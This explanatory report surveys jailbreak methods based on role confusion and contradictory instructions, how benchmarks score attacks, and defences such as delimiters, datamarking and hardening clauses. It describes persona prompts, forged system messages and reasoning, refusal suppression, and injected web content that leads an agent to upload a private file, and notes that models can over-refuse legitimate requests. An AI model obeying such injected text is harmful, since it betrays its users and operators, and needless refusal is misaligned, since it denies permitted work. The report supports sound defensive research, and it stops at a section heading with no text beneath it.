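# Role confusion and contradictory instructions as jailbreak methods, and whether prompt structure improves robustness

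## Message roles, instruction hierarchies and how a jailbreak is scored

A large language model is a program that continues text, and companies that offer one as a chat assistant train it to refuse requests that break their safety rules. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply with such a request anyway. Some jailbreaks work through role confusion, in which the model mistakes the source of some text, for example by treating a line the user typed as an order from the company running the service. Others use contradictory instructions, which no single reply can satisfy, so the model must ignore at least one and may ignore the safety rule. Developers try to prevent both through training and through prompt structure, which means the order of a prompt's parts, the labels on them and the boundaries between them. Researchers disagree about how much prompt structure helps. Following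 their experiments requires knowing what a model receives when someone types a question and how a test decides that an attack has worked.

### From conversation to string

The separate messages in a chat window reach the model as a single run of text. OpenAI's guide to its open gpt-oss models shows the conversion with a question about the weather. The conversation opens with a system message that gives the model's identity, the date and how much reasoning effort to use. Next, a developer message specifies a friendly tone and lists the weather functions the model may call. The user then asks what the weather is like in San Francisco. The model writes a line of reasoning saying it needs the weather function, then a tool call naming the city. Software outside the model runs the function and adds a tool message with the result, which is sunny with a temperature of 20.

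Before the model answers, the software joins all of this into one string. Each message in the string has a start marker, the name of its source, a marker for the start of the content, the content itself and an end marker. The string ends just after the opening of a new assistant message, and the model's continuation is the reply the user sees.

A message role labels each piece of text by its source: system, developer, user, assistant, reasoning or tool. Role tags are the special markers that open and close each message, and a chat template is the fixed format that joins messages and tags into a single string. Templates differ from model to model. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* shows that Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two chat models built on the same base model, mark a user's message with quite different tags. A model does much worse with the wrong tags. If the software leaves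 out the tag that opens the assistant's reply, some models continue the user's message instead of answering it.

*A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces role tags to a formatting habit from around 2020, when people typed "User:" and "Assistant:" into their prompts because a model might respond to a bare question with another question. In 2022, ChatGPT turned these typed labels into tags that software added. Tool and reasoning tags came later, each to solve an immediate engineering problem.

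Role tags are the only part of the prompt string that formally records where a piece of text came from. The model receives system text, web pages and its own earlier reasoning in a single stream. Cues such as tone, vocabulary, position, or a sentence announcing that a user wrote what follows can also suggest a source, but anyone who can put text into the prompt can produce them. Role tags are harder to fake. When a user of a hosted service types something that looks like a tag, the software can break it up into ordinary characters, so the model never receives the real marker.

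Even a genuine tag shows only how the application labelled the text. According to the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, the application always sets the message role, and developers may send "assistant" messages that no model wrote. Applications also use the user role as a catch-all for data they pass in. An article that a user pastes into the chat therefore has a user tag, whoever wrote it.

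### Persona and message role

In this literature, "role" can also mean a persona, a character the model is asked to play. In one Model Spec example, a developer tells the model "You are playing the role of a math tutor". A system message in Hugging Face's guide asks for replies in the style of a pirate. Adopting that persona does not change the message roles, which are still system for the request and assistant for the reply.

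"Role confusion" could refer to a model's persona or to message roles. A user who persuades a model to speak as a character with no rules has changed its persona, but every tag in the string is still correct, and the model may still identify the source of each piece of text correctly. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, to mean that untrusted text imitates a message role and inherits that role's authority. The paper treats the enclosing tags as the ground truth for where text belongs and compares them with the results of role probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. From here on, this report uses "role confusion" in the narrower sense and "persona" for attacks that rely on a character. A single prompt can use both methods.

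### The hierarchy as a rule

Message roles matter for safety because developers attach rank to them. The instruction hierarchy is the rule that instructions from higher-ranked sources win when instructions conflict. Wallace and colleagues formalised it in 2024 as something to train into a model. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, rank the sources system, developer, user, tool, from highest to lowest, and write the rule as a procedure on sets of replies. Let $\mathcal{B}_0$ be the set of all possible replies and $\mathcal{C}_i$ the set of replies that the $i$-th source, counted from the top, would accept. Then

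$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if some reply lies in both sets,} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each source in turn narrows the choice, unless its demands would leave nothing to choose from, in which case the procedure skips them.

Suppose the system message requires replies only in English, and the user asks for the capital of Australia in French. The system message limits the allowed replies to those in English. None of them can meet the user's request for French, so the model should disregard that request and answer, in English, that the capital is Canberra.

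Read literally, though, the formula gives a worse result. It treats the user's whole request as a single set containing only French replies about Australia's capital. That set has no overlap with the set of English replies, so the formula would discard the question along with the request for French. Guo and colleagues clearly do not intend this, since in their prose they discard only the conflicting instructions. The Model Spec avoids the problem by having the model collect every candidate instruction and check them individually, filtering out any that conflicts with a higher-ranking one.

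| Message role | Who supplies the text | Authority in the Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| System | OpenAI | Below the fixed "root" rules, above everyone else |
| Developer | The builder of the application | Above the user |
| User | The end user, or data the application passes in | Below the developer |
| Assistant, including reasoning | The model | None |
| Tool | A program, such as a web search | None |

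The last row of the table shows a real difference between the two versions. If a web page fetched by a tool contains a line asking for a rhyme at the end of the answer, the model should supply one under the formula of Guo and colleagues, because an English answer can end in a rhyme. Under the Model Spec, it should ignore the line, because tool output has no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction has delegated some to it. Tests of tool-using models generally need the Model Spec's stricter reading, because an instruction planted in a web page can do damage without contradicting anything the user said.

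The Model Spec has separate rules for conflicts between instructions of equal rank. The later of two conflicting user messages takes precedence, and the model should default to inaction if two of the Spec's own root rules conflict. Root rules outrank every message in the conversation, so a system message stating that the model is in a special testing mode without safety policies does not suspend them.

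### Jailbreak and prompt injection

People often use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. Simon Willison (2024), the software developer who coined the second term, has complained about this. By his definitions, reproduced in the maxime.sh blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into a model. Prompt injection attacks an application, and is possible only because the application joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt.

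Ye and colleagues instead define prompt injection as text from a low-ranked source gaining the authority of a higher-ranked one, which is the sense used here. A user who gets forbidden content by disguising a message as a system message has carried out both a jailbreak and a prompt injection. A user who gets the same content by pleading or inventing a sympathetic story has only jailbroken the model, because the model still treated the text as the user's. An email that makes an assistant write its summary in German is a prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks no safety rule. Ye and colleagues study only chat jailbreaks that impersonate a higher-ranked source, and they note that jailbreaking is broader.

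The instruction hierarchy does not cover all jailbreaks. Guo and colleagues apply it to jailbreaks by writing a safety policy into the system prompt, so that a harmful user request conflicts with the system message. When the safety rule exists only in the model's training, no message states it, so there is no conflict between messages for the hierarchy to resolve.

### Attack success rate and compliance rate

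The experiments repeatedly use two measures. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour, and the compliance rate is the share of tests with conflicting instructions in which the model follows the higher-ranked one. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, Ye and colleagues report attack success rates of 0 to 4 per cent for six OpenAI models given the plain requests and standard jailbreaks; 4 per cent is about a dozen requests.

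The compliance rate and the attack success rate often do not add up to 100 per cent. Say a tester runs the English-against-French conflict 100 times in varied wordings, and the model answers in English 80 times, in French 15 times, and returns nothing 5 times. The compliance rate is 80 per cent and the attack success rate is 15 per cent. The empty replies are not attack successes, because they give the attacker nothing. They do not count as compliance either under the protocol of *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), a set of 2,688 tests in which an empty reply is always a failure.

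A compliance rate of 80 per cent also does not show whether the model failed because of the conflicting instructions or because it could not do the task. Testers can check this with a non-conflict control, which keeps the English-only rule but has the user ask the question without mentioning French. If the model then answers in English 97 times out of 100, inability explains few of the twenty failures. McCauley and colleagues tested 32 model configurations. Average compliance was 84.6 per cent when the user contradicted the system message and 69.6 per cent when a tool result contained the conflicting instruction. On the matching controls, the averages were 96.6 and 98.3 per cent, so the conflict accounts for most of the failures.

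How a benchmark averages its tests can greatly change the headline score. A model that passes 81 of 90 formatting tests and 2 of 10 tests on forbidden tools passes 83 per cent of all tests, but it scores 55 per cent if the two categories have equal weight. McCauley and colleagues weight their categories equally to keep the large ones from dominating the score.

### How replies are scored

The simplest way to score a reply is with a short program, which can check whether the reply contains a secret PIN, whether it is valid JSON (a common data format) or which language it is in. Guo and colleagues score all their training tasks this way. Each of their programs checks only whether the reply follows the higher-ranked instruction, so the check stays valid whatever the attacker writes. But this method works only for a narrow range of tasks. They left jailbreaks out of the training set because no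 simple script can objectively determine whether a reply is harmful.

A tester can score an attack on an agent, a model that acts through tools, by what the agent does. Ye and colleagues ran 100 attacks on an agent that was supposed to summarise a web page and counted an attack as successful when the agent uploaded a private file to a remote server.

A second language model, following a written rubric, usually judges questions of meaning, such as whether a reply disparages a brand. In *IH-BENCHMARK*, 1,103 tests use such a judge, which picks one of four grades that the software converts to pass or fail. McCauley and colleagues compared the verdicts with human labels on 300 replies, 60 for each of their five judges, and found no disagreement. This is reassuring, but 60 replies per judge could easily have been too few to reveal a true error rate of a few per cent. Human labels are the reference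 standard here, but they cost too much to collect for every reply.

Refusals are the hardest responses to score. If the system message protects a PIN and the user demands it, a refusal keeps the secret and passes. But a model could learn to refuse every request involving a password, and it would still score very well on a test that contained only secrets. Guo and colleagues therefore include tasks in which the system message gives a password and states that it is not confidential, so a refusal fails. GPT-5-Mini, the model they set out to improve, scored 0.79 out of 1 on tests of this kind before training. *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a mathematics example in which the model should neither refuse nor fully comply with the user. The developer tells the model to help without giving the answer, and the user wants only the answer. The right reply is a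 hint, because a refusal would withhold the answer without helping the student.

At the strictest setting of the system-against-user tests in *IH-BENCHMARK*, the system message prescribes a refusal, and a reply passes only if it keeps the original rule and delivers that refusal. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 88.6 per cent at the middle setting and 41.1 per cent at the strictest. The model did not necessarily break the original rule more often at the strictest setting, because a reply that avoided a forbidden word would still fail there if it omitted the prescribed refusal.

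In McCauley and colleagues' tool tests, some of the instructions planted in web pages tell the model to refuse the user's request, so a refusal can mean that the attack succeeded.

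## The categories of jailbreak prompts used in behavioural tests

Testers sort jailbreak prompts into categories and report an attack success rate for each, because a single overall rate would not show how results differ between categories. For example, a model might resist every prompt that asks it to play a fictional character but still obey anyone who claims to be its operator. Testers have sorted prompts in several ways since 2023, so two papers can put the same prompt in unrelated categories or use the same category name for unrelated prompts.

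### The classifications of 2023

*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) sorts 78 prompts, collected from a website where people posted ways around ChatGPT's rules, into ten patterns of three types. Three of the researchers labelled the prompts separately, starting from eight patterns in an existing guide, then revised the list together until they agreed. A pretending prompt changes the setting of a request but keeps its purpose, for example by turning a question into a line in a play. An attention-shifting prompt also changes the purpose, asking the model to continue a story, translate a passage or run a program that yields the forbidden answer as a by-product. A privilege-escalation prompt tries to remove the restriction directly, for instance by declaring that the model now runs in an administrator's mode.

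Of the 78 prompts, 76 (97.44 per cent) used pretending, 14 (17.96 per cent) used privilege escalation and 5 (6.41 per cent) used attention shifting. The shares add up to about 122 per cent because one prompt could have several labels. Only two prompts did not use pretending, so at least 12 of the 14 privilege-escalation prompts also used it.

This overlap weakens one of the paper's findings. Liu and colleagues tested every prompt with 40 forbidden questions, five times each, on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and judged the replies by hand. They found that privilege-escalation prompts were more likely to succeed when they combined several techniques. But at most two prompts used privilege escalation alone, which is too few to separate the effect of claiming privilege from the effect of combining techniques.

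In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two failures of safety training to explain why such prompts work. They called one competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse unsafe requests, and a prompt can set the first two aims against the third. One such prompt asks the model to begin its reply with a cheerful agreement. The model follows the instruction because it looks harmless, and text that opens this way seldom turns into a refusal. When the researchers replaced the agreement with "Hello!", GPT-4 stopped producing the harmful answers.

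Their other explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from far more varied text than its safety training covers, so it may be able to decode a request in an unusual encoding without having learned to refuse anything like it.

Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96 per cent of the harmful requests tested, against models that included GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, but those rates are out of date. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested 1,500 jailbreaks, 1,000 assembled at random and 500 by experts, on requests about weapons and cyberattacks. None succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time in any domain against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random jailbreaks and 385 of the expert ones passed that threshold in at least one domain.

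The competing-objectives explanation is still useful because it covers the jailbreaks that the instruction hierarchy leaves out, in which the model's learned behaviours conflict with each other.

### Later taxonomies and fixed attack sets

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, merged the earlier lists into seven families, including impersonation, privilege escalation, persuasion and goal conflict. They used these families to label 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, in which 48 students attacked a small language model. Like Liu and colleagues, they started with prompts that people had written and allowed several labels per conversation.

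Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *JailBound*. They first defined nine attack types, then trained a language model to write a prompt for any given combination of attack type, kind of harm and subject area. Each prompt has exactly one attack-type label, chosen before the prompt is written. Prompts that deliberately mix tactics have their own type, "compositional / hybrid".

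*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts jailbreak prompts into five classes by how the attacker produced them: by hand, by automatic optimisation, with the help of another language model, by concealing the request, or over several turns. A persona prompt written by a person is therefore "manual", while the same wording found by a search program would be "optimisation-based". Two of the attacks in the paper give the model made-up examples of harmful compliance, but they fall into different classes because one uses a search to choose its examples.

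Neither scheme has a category for role confusion or for contradictory instructions. *JailBound* puts personas under "scenario nesting", appeals to authority under "persuasion and deception", invented examples of compliance under "contextual demonstration" and fake tool output under "code injection". Calculating a rate for role confusion would require reclassifying the prompts.

Researchers who study fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, usually need only a quick safety check that they can repeat after each run. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared six training methods and tested each resulting model with five fixed transformations: a forced agreeable opening, a persona that claims to have no restrictions, a role-play, a recasting named after Wikipedia and a translation into Zulu. Each transformation has a single template, so a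 change in the success rate between runs must come from the training or from chance.

The choice of transformations affects which training method looks safest. With the unrestricted persona, plain supervised fine-tuning on mathematics problems was one of the two most vulnerable methods. Averaged over all five transformations and all lengths of training, it had the second-lowest attack success rate of the six methods, at 8.5 per cent. A method that penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour had the highest, at 11.5 per cent. Averaging over training lengths accounts for part of this reversal, so the mix of attacks may not explain all of it.

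### Kinds of role confusion

For role confusion, it is more useful to divide the prompts by what the attacker imitates. Suppose a bookshop's assistant has a system message forbidding it to reveal how a novel ends, and a user's attack succeeds if the reply gives the ending away. Success alone does not prove that the model mistook the source of any text. It might have revealed the ending to anyone who asked, so each kind of imitation needs its own comparison.

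| Kind | What the user writes | Rule against rule | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | A request to play a gossip who spoils every plot | No spoilers, against staying in character | A character who keeps secrets |
| Claimed higher source | A note, supposedly from the shop's management, that allows spoilers | The real system message, against user text posing as one | The same permission in the user's own name |
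| Imitated conversation | An invented exchange in which the assistant gives away other endings | No spoilers, against consistency with "earlier" replies | An invented exchange about opening chapters only |
| Imitated reasoning | A passage in the style of the model's private deliberation, concluding that this ending is no secret | No spoilers, against a conclusion that looks like the model's own | The same argument as the user's opinion |

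A persona is the only category in the table that is not role confusion in the narrow sense. It is included because test suites often group it with real impersonation. Liu and colleagues classified playing a character as pretending, whereas *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) puts it under privilege escalation, together with emotional manipulation. The same paper notes that the literature also uses "privilege escalation" in an unrelated sense, to mean getting an agent to misuse access it already has, such as access to a user's email. An attacker can do this without overcoming a refusal, so a test that only counts refusals would miss it.

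Claims of authority need a similar distinction. A user who poses as the bookshop's management claims a higher rank in the instruction hierarchy, but a user who cites a famous professor does not, because professors have no rank in it. A model that complies because of the professor's name has been too easily persuaded, but it has not mistaken who is speaking. Giarrusso and colleagues classify claims of administrator status as privilege escalation and expert endorsements as persuasion. They also count text in capital letters as privilege escalation, on the grounds that it looks like a command.

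How an imitated conversation works depends on where the attacker can write. In the experiments of Wei and colleagues, attackers could type into the chat window but could not alter the system prompt or the message history. The invented exchange therefore sits inside a user message, and the attack works only if the model treats the user's text as its own earlier replies. Timm and colleagues also allow attacks that insert whole turns into the message history. Those invented replies have genuine assistant tags, so a model that interprets every tag correctly will still treat them as its own. Better role tags could help only in the first setting, so a test that pools the two will understate or overstate their value.

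When developers gave models a separate message for reasoning, attackers gained another kind of text to forge. Neither 2023 classification includes forged reasoning. Ye and colleagues use it in their attacks on chat models. The Model Spec gives the model's own reasoning no authority, so a forged version has none either. Any advantage must come from the model's tendency to continue from a conclusion it seems to have already reached.

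### Kinds of contradictory instructions

When instructions contradict each other, a model may correctly identify who wrote each part of the prompt and still fail. The same bookshop assistant can illustrate three of the four kinds of contradictory instructions, but the fourth doesn't require a rule about endings.

| Kind | What the user writes | Rule against rule | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
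| Open override | An instruction to ignore the rule about endings, then the question | The system message, against a user instruction that names it | The reply reveals the ending |
| Indirect breach | A request to summarise every chapter | The system message, against a task that never mentions it | The ending appears anywhere in the summary |
| Suppressed refusal | The question, with style rules that forbid apologies and explanations | No spoilers, against style rules that look harmless | The reply reveals the ending, whether or not it follows the style rules |
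| Equal rank | One message asking for one-sentence answers, a later one asking for three paragraphs | User against user | There is no attacker; the model passes if it follows the later message |

McCauley and colleagues test both open overrides and indirect breaches in *IH-BENCHMARK*. In an open override, the prompt makes the conflict with a rule explicit. In an indirect breach, the model has to infer the conflict, for example that a request to summarise every chapter breaks a rule against covering the last one, so a failure may mean only that the model did not detect it. The indirect form is also harder to score, because the model can follow the rule and still give the user most of what they asked for by summarising every chapter except the last. A scorer that accepts only refusals would wrongly mark that reply as a failure.

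Wei and colleagues introduced suppressed refusal, in which they gave GPT-4 lists of style rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal. They argue that the rules make the typical first words of a refusal less likely, and that once the reply has begun some other way, the model tends to continue it. They tested this by reversing the rules to encourage apologies instead of forbidding them. The model then produced no forbidden behaviour on any request in the data set, so a long list of rules alone does not explain the effect.

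These instructions often do not strictly contradict each other. The bookshop assistant could reply "Read it and find out", which contains no apology, explanation or spoiler. The style rules make such a reply less likely, but not impossible. Test designers should check that at least one acceptable reply exists. Otherwise, the test measures which rule the model breaks when it cannot follow them all.

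Jailbreak taxonomies rarely include conflicts between instructions of equal rank, and none of the nine types in *JailBound* covers them. They are still worth testing alongside open overrides, because the two together can expose a model that follows the order of messages and ignores their rank. Under the Model Spec, the later of two conflicting user messages takes precedence, so a model that always obeys the latest message will pass the equal-rank test. It will fail every open override, because the user's message comes after the system message.

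### One prompt in two categories

A user might ask the bookshop assistant to rehearse a scene in which it plays the shop's manager, announces that staff may now discuss endings, and then tells a customer how a particular novel ends. This prompt uses a persona, because the model plays a character. It also claims a higher source, because the permission comes from someone who would be entitled to give it.

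Liu and colleagues would probably have labelled the prompt as both pretending and privilege escalation. Under Wu and colleagues' scheme, it could count as scenario nesting, which includes role-play and administrative scenarios, as persuasion, which includes appeals to authority, or as a hybrid. Under Huang and colleagues' scheme, it is a manual jailbreak if a person wrote it, whatever it contains.

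How testers classify prompts that combine methods changes the results. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts. Forty use only a persona, and 4 of them succeed; forty use only a claim of authority, and 8 succeed; twenty use both, and 12 succeed. In total, 24 attempts succeed, but the success rate for each category depends on whether the tester counts the mixed prompts as persona prompts, authority prompts or a separate category.

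| Label given to the mixed prompts | Persona | Claimed authority | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 27% | 20% | – |
| Claimed authority | 10% | 33% | – |
| Both labels | 27% | 33% | – |
| A category of their own | 10% | 20% | 60% |

Personas look more dangerous in the first row, and claims of authority look more dangerous in the second. A developer who read only the category averages might train the model against the wrong category.

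*JailBound* puts mixed prompts in their own category, which had the highest success rate of the seven types for which the paper reports figures. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any automatic optimisation, mixed prompts succeeded 42.9 per cent of the time, compared with 31.6 per cent for scenario nesting and 27.9 per cent for persuasion. Mixing tactics may well make an attack stronger, but moving the mixed prompts into a separate category can also lower the rates of the types they came from, as in the last row of the table. The samples are also small: the standard test run has 169 attacks across all nine types, or about 19 per type, so one extra success can move a rate by roughly five points.

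The paper's overall success rate for the same model before optimisation is 16.4 per cent, which is lower than the rate for any of the seven types. Even if the two remaining types never succeeded, an equally weighted average of all nine would be about 22 per cent. Either those two types make up a large part of the test and rarely work, or the two sets of figures come from different samples. Either way, the overall rate is a poor guide to the rate for a typical category.

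Translating labels between schemes afterwards does not solve the problem. *SoK* (2026) maps other researchers' jailbreak categories onto its own detailed catalogue of prompt injections. One of those categories, which covers emotional, reciprocal and commitment-based persuasion, corresponds to four entries in the catalogue: emotional appeal, reciprocity, commitment and a charge of hypocrisy. Only someone with access to the original prompts could sort them into these four entries.

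Timm and colleagues avoid the choice by labelling the parts of a prompt. Their set has 67 components, and the tester can add or remove a persona, false authority, invented earlier turns or refusal suppression around a core request. Comparing attacks with and without a component shows its average effect on the success rate, even if it seldom appears alone. This is the best way around the overlap, but the components allow more than 100 million combinations, and the researchers could run only a small sample. The estimates also depend on how they chose the sample. Experts concentrated on a few effective components, whereas the random sample included some that made no difference or lowered the success rate.

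### What a sound test set contains

A test set needs the plain request as well as the disguised one. If a model answers 5 per cent of plain harmful requests and 8 per cent of the same requests in a role-play, the role-play has added three percentage points. Without the plain requests, a tester would attribute all eight points to the role-play. Wei and colleagues addressed this in their larger set by keeping only 317 requests, all of which both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 declined in plain form. Huang and colleagues report results for the plain requests alongside those for their attacks, as do Vennemeyer and colleagues.

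The disguised request must still ask for the same thing as the original. Huang and colleagues re-tested eleven jailbreak methods and found that several did much worse than their inventors had reported. These methods restate, split or repeatedly rewrite the request, which can change its meaning. The model then answers a different question, and a judge that checks only whether the model complied will count the attack as successful.

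The paper's comparison of automatic judges shows how much this matters. After removing replies that contained phrases such as "I'm sorry", the researchers labelled 330 replies from GPT-4o mini by hand, counting a success only if the reply fully answered the original question. Based on the published accuracy figures, 73 replies passed, an attack success rate of 22 per cent. On the same replies, the judge from a benchmark called JailbreakRadar would have counted about 305 successes (92 per cent), and the judge from StrongREJECT about 26 (8 per cent). Some of the gap reflects different definitions of success, and Huang and colleagues graded the other judges against their own definition. Even so, attack success rates from papers that use different judges are not comparable.

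Non-conflict controls show whether the model can handle the disguise. For the bookshop example, the control would keep the persona but ask how the novel begins, which the rule allows. If the model can't answer that in character, its failure to reveal the ending is not evidence of robustness. Huang and colleagues found that smaller models sometimes had lower attack success rates than larger ones because they lost track of complicated prompts and gave irrelevant replies. A second control keeps the forbidden question but makes the disguise neutral, as Wei and colleagues did with their plain greeting and inverted rules. It shows whether the suspected part of the disguise causes the effect or whether any extra text would.

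Finally, each category needs several wordings. Vennemeyer and colleagues use one template per transformation, which is enough to compare training methods on that template but not to measure how well a model resists personas in general. Running hundreds of harmful requests through one template gives a more precise result for that template but no information about others. Famous wordings are a particularly poor sample. Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well because companies patch the widely shared ones, so they wrote new versions of each idea. If four persona wordings succeed 1, 2, 3 and 30 per cent of the time, the test report should give all four figures as well as the 9 per cent average.

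## The view that marking and separating text makes models harder to override

A developer whose application fails a test like these often cannot retrain the model, because another company owns it. The prompt is easier to change, and many researchers and software companies expect changing it to help. They think a model often obeys the wrong text because nothing in the prompt clearly shows where that text came from.

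Suppose the bookshop's assistant also summarises customer reviews. The application pastes twenty reviews into a user message, below a request for a summary, and one review contains an instruction to answer in capital letters. The role tags correctly label the whole message as the user's, but nothing shows where the shop's request ends and the customers' text begins. A model that answers in capitals may have applied the instruction hierarchy correctly, given the information it had. If the application marks the reviews as reviews, the model has a basis for treating that instruction as text to summarise.

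Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, compared prompt injection to a weakness in early telephone networks, which sent control signals and voices down the same line. Engineers moved the control tones to frequencies outside the range of speech. This stopped accidental interference, but some callers learned to produce the tones and made free calls. Later networks carried the control signals on a separate channel. A language model has only one channel, and the researchers saw no straightforward way to give current models a second. Marking text is like moving the tones to another frequency, so by their analogy it should prevent accidents better than it prevents attacks.

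Still, marking and separating text takes few resources, works on models that the developer cannot alter and can be combined with any amount of training. Microsoft (2025) lists hardened system prompts among its preventive measures, along with spotlighting, its name for several ways of marking untrusted text. It has also built spotlighting into Prompt Shields, a product for developers. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), a paper describing a programming assistant, says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all recommend XML tags for organising complex prompts, because clear boundaries make a model less likely to apply an instruction to the wrong section.

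### Delimiters

The simplest measure is to put a delimiter before and after the untrusted text. In the bookshop prompt, the developer could add the line "REVIEWS BEGIN" above the first review and "REVIEWS END" below the last, and say in the system message that everything between them is material to summarise. These lines are meant to show the model where the data starts and stops, without changing the reviews.

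Hines and colleagues tested this on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing a variant of an instruction to abandon the task and reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if it replaced the whole reply, so a summary that mentioned the keyword did not count. About 60 per cent of the attacks succeeded against GPT-3.5-Turbo with no defence. A warning in the system prompt barely lowered that rate, while a warning combined with delimiters roughly halved it.

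Some separators work better than others. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) compares separators against variants of 20 strong attacks. Long strings of ordinary keyboard symbols with an explicit beginning and end worked best, and separators of ten or more characters consistently beat shorter ones. Emoji separators never brought attack success below 10 per cent, possibly because the model treated them as decoration.

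A fixed delimiter is no longer secret once someone leaks the prompt, so Hines and colleagues suggest generating a new random marker for every request. Five characters drawn from a set of 30 give $30^5$, or 24.3 million, possible markers, and an attacker has one guess per request.

*Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026) compares changing separators with fixed ones, with 100 attempts per condition. One attack text succeeded 88 times against the fixed separators and 38 times against the changing ones, and a weaker text's successes fell from 9 to none. On a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the stronger text's successes fell only from 45 to 38, which could easily be chance. The attacker could not have known the changing separators in advance, so the successes against them did not depend on copying them.

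### Marking or encoding the untrusted text

Delimiters mark only the start and end of a passage. Hines and colleagues describe a technique called datamarking, in which the application puts a mark throughout the text. For instance, it can replace every space with a caret, so that a review reads "A^charming^story^about^a^lighthouse". The system message explains the mark and tells the model to take no instructions from text that contains it. An instruction in the middle of a long review is then marked too, however far it is from a delimiter.

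In summarisation tasks, datamarking cut the attack success rate against GPT-3.5-Turbo from roughly 50 per cent to 3.1 per cent, and against an older model, text-davinci-003, from 40 per cent to zero. When the models answered questions about a document, 8 per cent of attacks still succeeded against GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 per cent against GPT-4. Datamarking did not worsen GPT-3.5-Turbo's performance on four standard language benchmarks.

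Encoding goes further. The application converts the reviews into base64, a standard scheme that turns text into letters, digits and a few symbols, so that the data looks nothing like an instruction, and the model decodes it as it works. Attack success against GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to zero on summarisation and 1.8 per cent on question answering. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo often decoded the text wrongly, which badly hurt its performance on ordinary tasks, so the researchers recommended encoding only for the most capable models. They advised against using delimiters alone.

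These rates are now mainly of historical interest, since the models date from 2023 or earlier and all the attacks were variations on one simple request. Hines and colleagues also admitted that they did not clearly understand why spotlighting worked. A later experiment suggests an explanation that does not fit the view well. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version of spotlighting that inserts a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. The markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens, the short chunks in which a model reads text, which made the model much less likely to recognise the planted words as a command.

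If that is the main reason, the mark works more by disrupting how the model reads the text than by labelling it. The finding may not carry over fully to Hines and colleagues' version, which keeps each word intact, although replacing the spaces also changes how a model divides text into tokens. They always explained the mark in the system prompt as well, so their results cannot separate the effect of labelling from that of disruption.

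### Repeating the task after the untrusted text

A developer can also repeat the request after the reviews, so that the model reads "summarise these reviews" immediately before it answers. The rationale in *No More, No Less* (2026) is that the last text the model reads is then the original task rather than a tool's output. *RAISED* (2026) calls this technique prompt sandwiching. Its software adds the reminder in a user message after every tool response, so the reminder also has a higher rank than the tool output.

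Later text may have more influence. Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *ToolHazard* that planted instructions worked better near the end of a tool result, where a reminder would have to compete with them.

The effect of repetition is harder to judge because researchers rarely test it alone. The default reminder in *No More, No Less* also includes a warning that the text above it is untrusted. *Reasoning Hijacking* (2026) tests a long warning, a short warning and a "sandwich" separately, but the sandwich both repeats the task and encloses the data in delimiters. A good score for the reminder or the sandwich could therefore come from the warning or the delimiters rather than the repetition.

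Repeating the task also ties the model to the user's original wording. This is fine for a summary, but if the user changes their mind halfway through a long job, the software would need to update the reminder.

### Hardening clauses

Hardening adds wording that tells the model to refuse overrides or to distrust some of its input. It differs from delimiters and marks, which identify the parts of a prompt but don't tell the model how to treat instructions inside them.

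In Hines and colleagues' experiments, a warning alone gave GPT-3.5-Turbo almost no protection. Tests on newer models have had better results. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as command-line agents, with attacks hidden in files, settings and terminal output. On a subset of tests where attacks often succeeded, hardening cut the average attack success rate from 58.2 to 14.3 per cent. Separate classifiers built to detect unsafe chat messages left it at about 44 per cent. The 43.9-point fall from hardening applies only to that subset, since the average rate across the whole benchmark was 19.6 per cent. Hardening also made some models less useful on the legitimate task.

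A possible drawback is that a model may learn to reject legitimate instructions from tools. *RAISED* includes a harmless task in which an inventory service returns an instruction to retry with an updated version number, and an agent that refuses every instruction in tool output cannot finish it. A hardening clause needs to allow such guidance but rule out a change of task.

Developers often use several measures together, which makes it hard to tell which one produced a good result. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a content filter lowered average attack success from 73.2 to 41.0 per cent, and adding boundary markers and privilege separation lowered it by another 17.6 points, to 23.4 per cent. These figures don't separate the effect of the markers from that of privilege separation.

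### Hardening in IH-BENCHMARK

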